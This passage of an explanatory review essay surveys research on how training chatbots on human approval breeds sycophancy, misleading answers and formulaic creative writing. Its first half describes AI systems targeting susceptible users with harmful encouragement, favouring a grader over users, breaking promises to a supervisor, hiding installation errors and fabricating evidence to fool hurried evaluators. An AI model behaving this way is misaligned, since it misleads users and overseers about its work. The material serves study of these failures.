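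*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. It compares preferences from paid crowd workers who imagined themselves as the user, visitors to Chatbot Arena, and annotators in five countries who took part in a project on diverse values. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the claim, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

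| Type of claim | Crowd workers | Chatbot Arena visitors | Five-country annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Crowd workers and visitors had almost the same preference for agreement with valid factual claims, where agreement is usually right. They differed most on invalid moral or personal claims, where the visitors strongly favoured agreement. As the stakes rose from low to high, the visitors' preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowd workers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

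This pattern fits the conjecture, but the three groups also saw different prompts and answers and had different instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters generally like flattery. In all three groups, the most common result was two equally agreeable answers.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can bias many paid raters in the same direction. Developers often check quality by measuring how much raters agree, but this check will miss a bias that they all share.

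A chatbot trained on user feedback can also learn to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and advice about risky choices. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving normally with everyone else.

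Harmful encouragement can raise average approval if a chatbot gives it only to susceptible users. Suppose the encouragement raises approval from 50% to 90% among the 2% of users who are susceptible but lowers approval from 70% to 20% among the others. Giving it to everyone would cut average approval from 69.6% to 21.4%, while giving it only to the susceptible users would raise the average to 70.4%. Training rewards the second policy, and a developer who watches the average would see only a slight improvement.

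Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. This helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Language models played all the users, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce such targeting, but they don't measure how often feedback from real users does.

### What flattery does to people who like it

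Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how sycophantic chatbots affect people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were afterwards more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

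Thumbs-up ratings would therefore have favoured the flattering version. It is less clear that these people would withdraw their approval later, because flattery makes them surer that they were right and so gives them less reason to doubt the advice. Even if they stay satisfied, the other person in the conflict may have missed out on an apology. A better check would be to tell participants that person's side, then ask them to rate the advice again.

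No single score shows how much current chatbots flatter, since researchers use different definitions, tests and judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models in 2026 with 3,298 messages designed to draw out undue agreement. They counted an answer as a failure if it did not challenge a claim that needed correcting. When they put a profile of the user directly before the message, failures rose by 7 percentage points on average. A past conversation full of personal details also increased failures, even if it belonged to a different user, while a long analytical text slightly reduced them. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore flatter them more than they do in standard tests. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

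### Training that favours the grader

A chatbot rewarded for long answers and for agreement might learn these as two separate habits. It might also learn a more general habit of producing whatever its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, seems to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the general habit in four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, all from a single training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

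The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's grader favoured one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and that users favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was giving the grader more weight than the users. For other pairs of copies, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

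On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities, such as users and leadership, against each other, the results changed little during training. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests but small or uncertain on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

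| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finished tasks | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

So the late version's honesty depended heavily on what the documents stated about the grader. This version would have looked more trustworthy than the early one on a test that rewards honesty.

The grader in these documents was a program that scores code, so the study doesn't show that models learn to work out what human raters like, or that flattery grows for the same reason. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and suggest that a model trained on human ratings might respond to its grader most strongly in conversation. Researchers could use their method to test this by training copies of a chatbot on documents stating that raters reward blunt criticism while users prefer praise,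 and counting how often each copy flatters.

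## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The judges couldn't tell the difference on a flat screen. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

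Christiano and colleagues found another kind of failure in the same project. In one test, they replaced the human judges with software that compared clips of the video game Pong by the game's true score. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The judge was accurate but the reward model was flawed, so collecting new comparisons during training could correct the model. New comparisons would not have corrected the robot hand, because the human judges were mistaken and would have kept approving what it did.

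### Judging from part of the record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mathematically modelled an AI system that sees everything and a judge who sees only a partial record. The judge estimates how likely each possible explanation of the record is, then rates the record by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by probability. Training on such ratings rewards whatever looks best to the judge, whether or not it is best.

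In one example, an AI assistant installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, install it normally, or install it with a command that hides error messages. If it hides the errors and the installation fails, the log contains nothing about the package, just as if the assistant had skipped it.

Suppose the installation works half the time. To the user, a success is worth 6, skipping the package is worth 0, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4, because the user discovers it too late. Let *p* be the probability the user assigns to an empty log hiding a failure. An empty log then looks worth −4*p*.

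| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −4*p* |
| Installs it and shows errors | 2 | 2 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 1 | 3 − 2*p* |

Hiding errors looks best to the user whenever *p* is below one half. Even a user who suspects a hidden failure 40% of the time would rate hiding errors at 2.2, and so train the assistant to hide them.

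Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The system scores better because the judge overestimates its work more. A judge who is too suspicious can cause what they call *overjustification*, where the system gives up some real value to prove that it has done its job, for instance by printing long logs the user would rather not read. They compare such a system to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

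Their main theorem states that if the best-looking behaviour and the truly best behaviour differ, the best-looking one must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on a simple identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Switching from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value increases. This difference can increase only if the judge overestimates more or underestimates less. In the software example with *p* = 0.1, switching to hidden errors raises the difference from 0 to 1.8, all of it from overestimation.

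The theorem assumes unlimited ratings from a judge who has fixed values and usually picks whatever looks better. Misleading behaviour can therefore arise even if the judges are careful, though the theorem doesn't establish how often it will happen or how much harm it will do. The result also depends on the judge not knowing the system's habits. A user who knew that the assistant always hid errors would set *p* to 1, and hiding errors would then appear to be worth 1, its true value.

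Lang and colleagues also tested whether training can correct for a judge's limited view, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected training found the truly best behaviour in three of four cases, one of them by luck, while standard training found it in none. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of ratings could have revealed that the judge valued these two behaviours differently.

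### Three minutes to check an answer

A judge may also have the whole record but lack the time to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training.

The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a small language model had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argue for its choice. In the programming task, another small model had to write a program that solved a puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that puzzle, 34 on average.

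Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two separate runs. One run used a reward model that learned from people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them, and the other used one that learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. They chose this rule because student evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The rule agreed with the evaluators (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

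They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

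| Training run | Wrong outputs that people approved, before → after | Mistaken verdicts overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three runs, but correctness hardly changed. False approval rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, though the paper's summary writes these increases as percentages. In relative terms, people approved wrong outputs about 60% more often than before. After the first reading run, they were mistaken more than half the time.

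Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. Readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people weren't responsible either, since at least 71% of the evaluators in every run made more mistakes.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models answered correctly more often, and false approvals increased far less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

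### What made the answers convincing

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but what it made up before training was often irrelevant or made no sense. After training, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, it quoted real fragments of the passage that didn't support its answer. Its arguments also supported the same answer throughout after training, whereas earlier ones sometimes switched partway to supporting the other answer.

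Some of these changes are better writing, since a consistent, relevant argument is easier to follow. But readers reasonably treat incoherence as a sign that an answer may be wrong, and training removed the incoherence without removing the mistakes.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer of the small named functions that programmers use to divide up a task. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on running three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

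An automatic detector didn't help either. It did little better than guessing on these programs, although a similar method had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the experiment but ended up questioning it. They repeated the reading run based on Chatbot Arena votes and, like the original team, saw reward rise and accuracy fall slightly during training. But their trained models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter. The original team's model had answered "B" to 88.5% of them even before preference training. With two possible answers, always choosing "B" is right about half the time.

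This happened because the training code cut the text that the model received to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether a quotation was real.

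The original paper's appendix shows that the reward model's inputs didn't include a passage, but the main text doesn't mention this or the shortened stories. The model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to recognise it. So making arguments sound better was by far the easiest way to raise the reward.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, which required a newer language model that could read longer texts. They also had the new model reason before choosing an answer, and gave the reward model fuller instructions, including a system for marking quotations that matched the passage. With all these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original experiment.

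When Chandna and colleagues took the full passages away again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the passages explains most of the improvement. But even without the passages, the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have removed that pattern, and the researchers did not test which.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. They looked for a rising reward combined with falling accuracy, but wrong answers can become more persuasive while accuracy stays the same or improves. Their test is also less direct because the system for marking quotations worked against one of the main tactics that had fooled people in the original study.

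They also left out the reading run based on human verdicts, although its reward model had the same blind spot. Each new run took eight high-end chips about three days, which was a lot for an academic budget. For programming, they inspected the data but did not retrain the model. The software had cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. They thought these limits were unlikely to explain most of the programming result.

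### How the original team replied

The original team replied that the limits were deliberate. People in a hurry can't check every answer against a long document, so the team meant to imitate them with a reward model that didn't have the document. The team added that training software often shortens texts, and that many companies may not be able to afford training on long ones. They had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they stood by their description of the effect as unintended.

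Chandna and colleagues reply that judges in the earlier research that inspired this design had other help, such as debates between opposing sides and checked quotations. They would count both omissions as major bugs in a commercial system, and they think the flaws greatly inflated the results. They accept the general argument that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in real products. They question how often it happens when paid annotators supply the ratings.

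### What the experiment still shows

The evaluators had the passages that the reward model lacked, yet they approved far more wrong answers after the model's training. Fixing the code would change what the model learns, but not what these evaluators approved. Persuasive habits that a model learns from a badly informed judge can therefore also work on better-informed people who are short of time.

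The criticism affects the programming result less, since most of the puzzle descriptions reached the model intact. That result is also less surprising, because the training rewarded programs for passing a couple of simple tests, and the evaluators judged them partly by running a few simple tests of their own.

The experiment is poor evidence about ordinary preference training, at least for reading. It can't show that such training fails to improve accuracy, because the model had so little information to work with. The control run weakens this criticism slightly if it used the same shortened passages. In that case, the model learned something about right answers when correctness was rewarded, perhaps from clues in the wording of the questions, so honest improvement would have been difficult but not impossible.

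Neither team tested the combination closest to everyday use, in which the model has the whole document and the judge has only skimmed it. In the original experiment, both the model and its judge were badly informed, while in the successful rerun both had the full passage. Lang and colleagues' theory covers the untested combination but can't predict how people would respond to it. Having the full passage might make it easier for the model to support the right answer with genuine evidence, but it would also give the model more material for a misleadingly selective argument.

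### Are hurried judges realistic?

Much human feedback comes from people with less time than these evaluators had. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took a few seconds per comparison, and Wen and colleagues point out that visitors to public leaderboards may take about a minute. People can also rate an answer without seeing the information behind it, as when a ChatGPT user presses the thumbs-up button after a web search without having seen the pages the answer is based on.

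Human judgements can be unreliable even when nothing is hidden from the raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings collected for preference training. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistencies biased the ratings in particular directions, so hiring more annotators of the same kind would not average them out.

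These ratings concerned values, where there may be no agreed answer, so they don't show that anyone accepted a factual error. They do weaken the assumption that ordinary annotators provide a much less noisy signal than the reward models in the disputed experiment. But a noisy signal can still favour correct answers overall, whereas a reward model without the passage had almost no basis for favouring them.

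### Approval before and after a purchase

Other experiments have tested advice to shoppers, where an assistant can win approval with claims that the buyer can't yet check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%. The training also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to create a false impression). All four also increased on political questions, but only modestly. These counts don't measure whether the language misled anyone.

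*RLHS* (2025) tested this more directly with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. It compared an assistant trained on immediate approval with one trained on feedback that accounted for later consequences. People were slightly more satisfied with the first assistant right after getting advice, but their satisfaction with it dropped sharply once they saw how their purchases turned out. People advised by the second assistant made better purchases and had fewer regrets, measured by whether they chose to keep or return the item.

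This comes close to the test for exploitation, because people judged the advice again after learning more. It also doesn't depend on the disputed reading experiment. But shopping suits the test unusually well, since a buyer soon discovers whether a product has the promised features. Someone who takes bad advice about a career or an investment may not find out for years, and may never learn that the advice was the cause.

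## Do works and ideas that win quick approval turn out to be shallow?

Someone who enjoys a poem may never have a reason to reconsider it, because nothing happens later to show whether it was any good, as happens when a purchase disappoints a shopper. Critics who call AI-made stories and pictures shallow mean that these works please people at once but offer little afterwards. That claim is about people's second judgement, but most experiments on the subject record only their first.

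### Why easy things please

In 2004 the psychologists Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman proposed that people like something more when it is easier to process, which includes being easier to see, recognise and understand. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) lists experiments that fit the theory, in which people preferred familiar symbols, typical examples of a category, clear outlines, and objects shown from the angle that makes them easiest to recognise.

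Ease of processing would pull a search towards the typical and familiar, rather than towards exaggeration as peak shift would. But ease can't be the only influence on taste. If liking always rose with ease, the simplest pictures would win every vote, but the viewers of Electric Sheep preferred fractals of intermediate density to very plain ones.

Ease of processing may help to explain the appeal of *kitsch*, a word that painters and art dealers in Munich began using around 1870 for cheap artistic goods. The philosopher Tomas Kulka proposed three criteria for it in 1996:

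- It depicts something that reliably stirs a stock emotion, one that most people share, such as tenderness towards children or the sadness of lost love.
- People can identify the subject instantly and without effort, which requires competent work in a conventional style.
- It does not substantially enrich what people already associate with the subject.

An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet meets all three criteria. It may delight someone who was once happy in Paris, but the delight comes from the memory, and the magnet adds nothing to it. A quick vote can reflect the emotion and the ease of recognition, but not whether a work has enriched anything, since that may take time to become clear.

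Klinge and colleagues argue that language models will almost inevitably write kitsch. A model trained to predict the next word assigns higher probability to common continuations, so its writing will be conventional in style and express familiar emotions. Preference training then pushes it towards whatever most raters like.

### Ten pairs of stories

To test whether readers notice, one study took ten winning entries of about 500 words each from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o summed up each story's premise in a sentence, then wrote a new story of the same length from that sentence alone. One human story follows a man on a park bench who sips from a hidden bottle, and only gradually reveals that his daughter disappeared while he was drunk. In the AI version, a father sits in a dark room with whiskey in one hand and his dead daughter's toy lion in the other. At the end, he resolves to honour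 her memory by changing.

In a pilot study, 60 people chose the kitschier story in each pair without knowing who had written it. They picked the AI story 50.7% of the time, about what guessing would produce. But when Klinge and colleagues read the participants' own definitions of kitsch, they found that people meant different things by the word. So in the main study, they asked 101 new readers to choose one of four definitions and apply it to five pairs of stories. These readers picked the AI story as kitschier 59.5% of the time overall. When asked which story they had enjoyed more, they chose the AI story 67% of the time.

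| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | AI story judged kitschier | Chance of enjoying the AI story more if the human story seemed kitschier | Chance of enjoying the AI story more if it seemed kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% | 50% | 64% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 52% | 80% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 91% | 29% |
| Quirky, for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64% | 72% |

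All four groups preferred the AI stories by similar margins. The gap between 85.1% and 31.8% therefore comes from how readers understood the word "kitsch", not from a difference in taste. Readers who took it to mean bad art mostly applied it to the story they had enjoyed less, which was usually the human one. Readers who took it to mean ease of reading tended to enjoy a story more if they found it kitschy, as the theory predicts.

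The method may have made the AI stories more sentimental than they had to be. The premise given to the model for the story about the father named the "heartbreaking guilt and despair" that the human writer had let the reader discover. The stories also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already old when the study appeared in April 2026, and later models may write differently. Klinge and colleagues did not test a model from before preference training, so they can't show that this training made the stories kitschy.

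Readers took about 22 minutes on average to read some 5,000 words and answer the questions, which leaves little time for a second reading. The study shows that people can enjoy a story while recognising it as sentimental, but not that they would later think less of it.

### Poems by ChatGPT and by Shakespeare

The best-known experiments of this kind used poetry. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery took poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in each poet's style. They kept the first five for each poet, regardless of quality. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*, 1,634 people judged whether a human or an AI had written each of ten poems. They attributed the AI poems to humans more often than the poets' own, and the five poems they least often attributed to a human were all by real poets.

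Porter and Machery asked another 696 people to rate poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. They told one group that humans had written the poems, told a second that AI had, and told a third nothing about the source. The third group rated the AI poems more highly than the human ones. The group told that AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than the group told that humans had, regardless of who had written them.

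Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI poems partly because those poems were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they complained more often that human poems "don't make sense" than that AI poems don't. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, accepts this explanation and points out that about 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most. Two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge.

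Davis considers the AI poems staggeringly banal and very alike. He found that a reader could identify about 88% of the poems correctly by attributing to ChatGPT every Shakespearean sonnet, every single couplet, and every poem in four-line stanzas with one of two simple rhyme schemes. The participants evidently didn't know what to look for.

The choice of poets also matters. Davis notes that most of them did not write for a mass audience, and he suspects that Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost would have done better. The experiment therefore compared easy poems with difficult ones as much as AI with people. Some readers preferred easy verse long before AI wrote any. Davis recalls a similar exercise that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems, and many students praised bombast by Alfred Noyes and a sentimental ballad but disliked a sonnet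 by John Donne.

Later studies found similar results with other poems and readers. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech speakers rated AI poems about as highly as human ones or higher, but found a poem less imaginative if they believed AI had written it. Some knowledge of poetry may not help people tell the two apart. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 evaluators who knew English poetry correctly identified only 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. That result doesn't show which poems they liked.

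### When people learn who made it

Liking a work makes people more likely to think a person made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of the 230 people whom Porter and Machery had told nothing about the poems' source. For each extra point a reader gave a poem on a seven-point scale, the reader was 11.5 percentage points more likely to then credit it to a human.

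Chen and colleagues found the same link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it in a much larger online test. In it, 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI, and 26 were AI-made. The median participant got 60% right. People thought their favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others who judged the same pictures thought so 54.6% of the time. The link was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones. Even among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47% of those who named a favourite chose an AI-made picture.

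Many people may therefore approve of an AI-made work because they think a person made it, or they may like it and conclude that a person must have made it. Their approval may drop if they learn the truth. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image lower after learning that AI had made it. This technically meets the test for exploitation, since the same people approved less once they knew more. But the label "AI" also lowered people's ratings of poems by real poets. The drop shows that people care who made a work, but it isn't evidence that the work is shallow.

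### Trained readers and general readers

If AI writing were shallow in a way that takes practice to notice, trained readers should like it less than other readers. To test this, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), asked graduates of leading American writing programmes and three chatbots to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. Then 28 of these trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

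The researchers also further trained ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate version for each. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage as better written. The figures for the ordinary chatbots are calculated from the reported odds ratios.

| Readers | Ordinary chatbots | ChatGPT trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
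| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The two groups clearly wanted different things from the ordinary chatbots' prose. The general readers also differed among themselves, and their 57% was a slight majority among people with many different tastes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.08 on the quality of these passages, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers.

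The second column counts against the idea that prose must be shallow to please general readers. After further training on an author's books, ChatGPT wrote passages that both groups preferred to the human ones. That training rewarded imitation of good prose instead of high ratings. It also removed habits that the trained writers disliked, especially clichés. These writers tended to dislike passages that software could easily identify as AI-written, but clichés and similar features explained only about 16% of that link. The results come from short passages and models released by 2024, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether either kind of prose stays enjoyable over a whole novel.

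*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) analysed five earlier experiments with 101 readers and found that experts and other readers gave different weight to the features of a story. Business students preferred AI-written film synopses 57.6% of the time. Literature students preferred AI stories 23.0% of the time, and two panels of literary experts preferred them only 13.1% and 2.2%. These figures can't be compared directly, because the experts compared AI stories with the work of a well-known novelist or stories from *The New Yorker*, while the business students compared a small model's synopses with those of average writers.

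Marco and colleagues therefore estimated which features best predicted each reader's choices. A program with no information about the readers' backgrounds sorted them into two groups. One group, mostly general readers, gave most weight to readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. The other, mostly experts, cared more about variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes of emotion. The human stories that experts favoured had a less cheerful tone and less closely connected sentences than the AI stories, and both qualities tend to make a story harder to take in.

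### Eyeball kicks

A different complaint is that some prose looks difficult but isn't worth the effort. The blogger nostalgebraist examined fiction by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025, in a post called *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*. The fiction was full of flashy phrases that impress a reader immediately, which nostalgebraist calls "eyeball kicks", a term borrowed from the poet Allen Ginsberg. In one example, a woman's shadow comes unspooled from her feet and she finds it coiled under the kitchen table. Another writer, Coagulopath, noticed that several models draw on the same few dozen images, such as echoes, whispers and heartbeats, and often pair something abstract with something concrete.

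In a comment on the Substack newsletter justismills, Coagulopath discusses R1's description of itself as the result of trying to "carve God from the wood of your own hunger". He writes that the line seems profound until one thinks about it for a few seconds and finds no thought in it. If most readers reacted like this, eyeball kicks would be a very clear case of exploitation, because readers' approval would disappear almost as soon as they understood the sentence. So far, the evidence comes from a few attentive writers.

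Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more lenient in a May 2026 post. He thinks many of R1's phrases make sense and become irritating mainly because they turn up every few sentences. A person who rates one story at a time can't notice that the same trick appears in thousands of others. Each rating may be fair, and the rater may still approve of the story a week later, but a search that adds up such ratings can produce a collection that bores anyone who reads much of it.

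Alexander suggests that ratings caused the habit. He thinks the models produced various styles, raters with little training picked the ones they liked, and the models learned a few simple tricks that work on such readers. This is conjecture, since he writes only that R1 and a similar experimental model from OpenAI were "likely" trained this way, and he presents no record of what raters chose. The models may instead have picked up the style from overwritten fiction in their training text, or from an automatic judge.

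Work by Ximing Lu and others, cited by Marco and colleagues, offers some indirect support. They measured how much of a text can be pieced together from existing web pages, and by that measure, preference training reduced the originality of models' writing by about 30%. This fits a search that settles on a few successful tricks, but it doesn't show that raters rewarded eyeball kicks. To test this, a developer could count eyeball kicks in the same model's writing before and after preference training, and check whether raters preferred the outputs that contained them.

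People also write showily when a grader decides their future. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer who had forty minutes to write a school-leaving essay that could determine which secondary school a pupil attended. Teachers told pupils to open with a proverb and to replace plain verbs such as "walked" with "wow words" from lists. The writer now finds that readers mistake this style for ChatGPT's.

Many people say that AI-made pictures share a glossy look too. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a commentary on Gwern's website, calls it "the Midjourney look", after a popular image generator, and links it to preference training. It argues that the training makes a typical output look better but reduces variety, a loss that a casual user won't notice. The argument is plausible and resembles Alexander's point about repetition, but it is one commentator's observation. Testing it would require showing people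 pictures made by the same generator before and after preference training, and asking their opinion at first and again after they had seen a few hundred of each.

### Is "shallow" only a word for what critics dislike?

Critics have long called popular pleasures shallow, but some of the people quoted here doubt that critics have the right to. Alexander defines bad taste as the overuse of easy tricks that everyone naturally likes, such as bright colours, cute animals and smiling faces. But he is sceptical that refined taste brings more pleasure. His small daughter gets more joy from the song "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers getting from anything. He argues that if artists gave up every trick that experts look down on, most people would find almost everything ugly.

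Davis similarly allows that a reader may reasonably prefer ChatGPT's cheerful, shallow imitation of Walt Whitman's poem, though he thinks the original is incomparably better and that this is close to an objective truth. Marco and colleagues doubt that there is a single standard of good writing. Stefan Ortlieb, one of the researchers behind the story study, has proposed with Claus-Christian Carbon that people want kitsch when they feel vulnerable and sneer at it when they feel safe. If so, the same person might reasonably want an easy story on a bad day and a hard one on a good day.

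Expert verdicts can't settle whether quickly approved works are shallow, because informed judgement here means the same person's later judgement. A writing degree gives readers more practice, but it may also change what they value. After reading more chatbot prose, some general readers might come to share the trained writers' dislike of clichés, while others might enjoy such prose all their lives.

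None of these experiments with stories and poems measured readers' opinions again after they had spent time with the works, so none of them shows exploitation. The earlier study of Kinkade's landscapes comes closer, because it found that viewers liked the paintings less as they saw them more often. Klinge and colleagues could send readers both versions of a story and ask a month later which one they remembered, had reread or would give to a friend. The theory of easy processing suggests that readers might come to like a difficult poem more as rereading makes it easier, while their liking for an already easy poem would grow little.

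### Research ideas before and after the work

Research ideas allow a better test, because someone can carry them out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 language technology researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. A program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, produced competing ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and ranked them by repeatedly judging which of two was better. Si and colleagues had tested this ranking method by checking whether it could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones, so the AI ideas already came from a search guided by a stand-in for expert reviewers.

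Another program rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source. They rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas also seemed somewhat more exciting to them, but the overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) and hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.10). The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since most writers thought of their idea on the spot and on average ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

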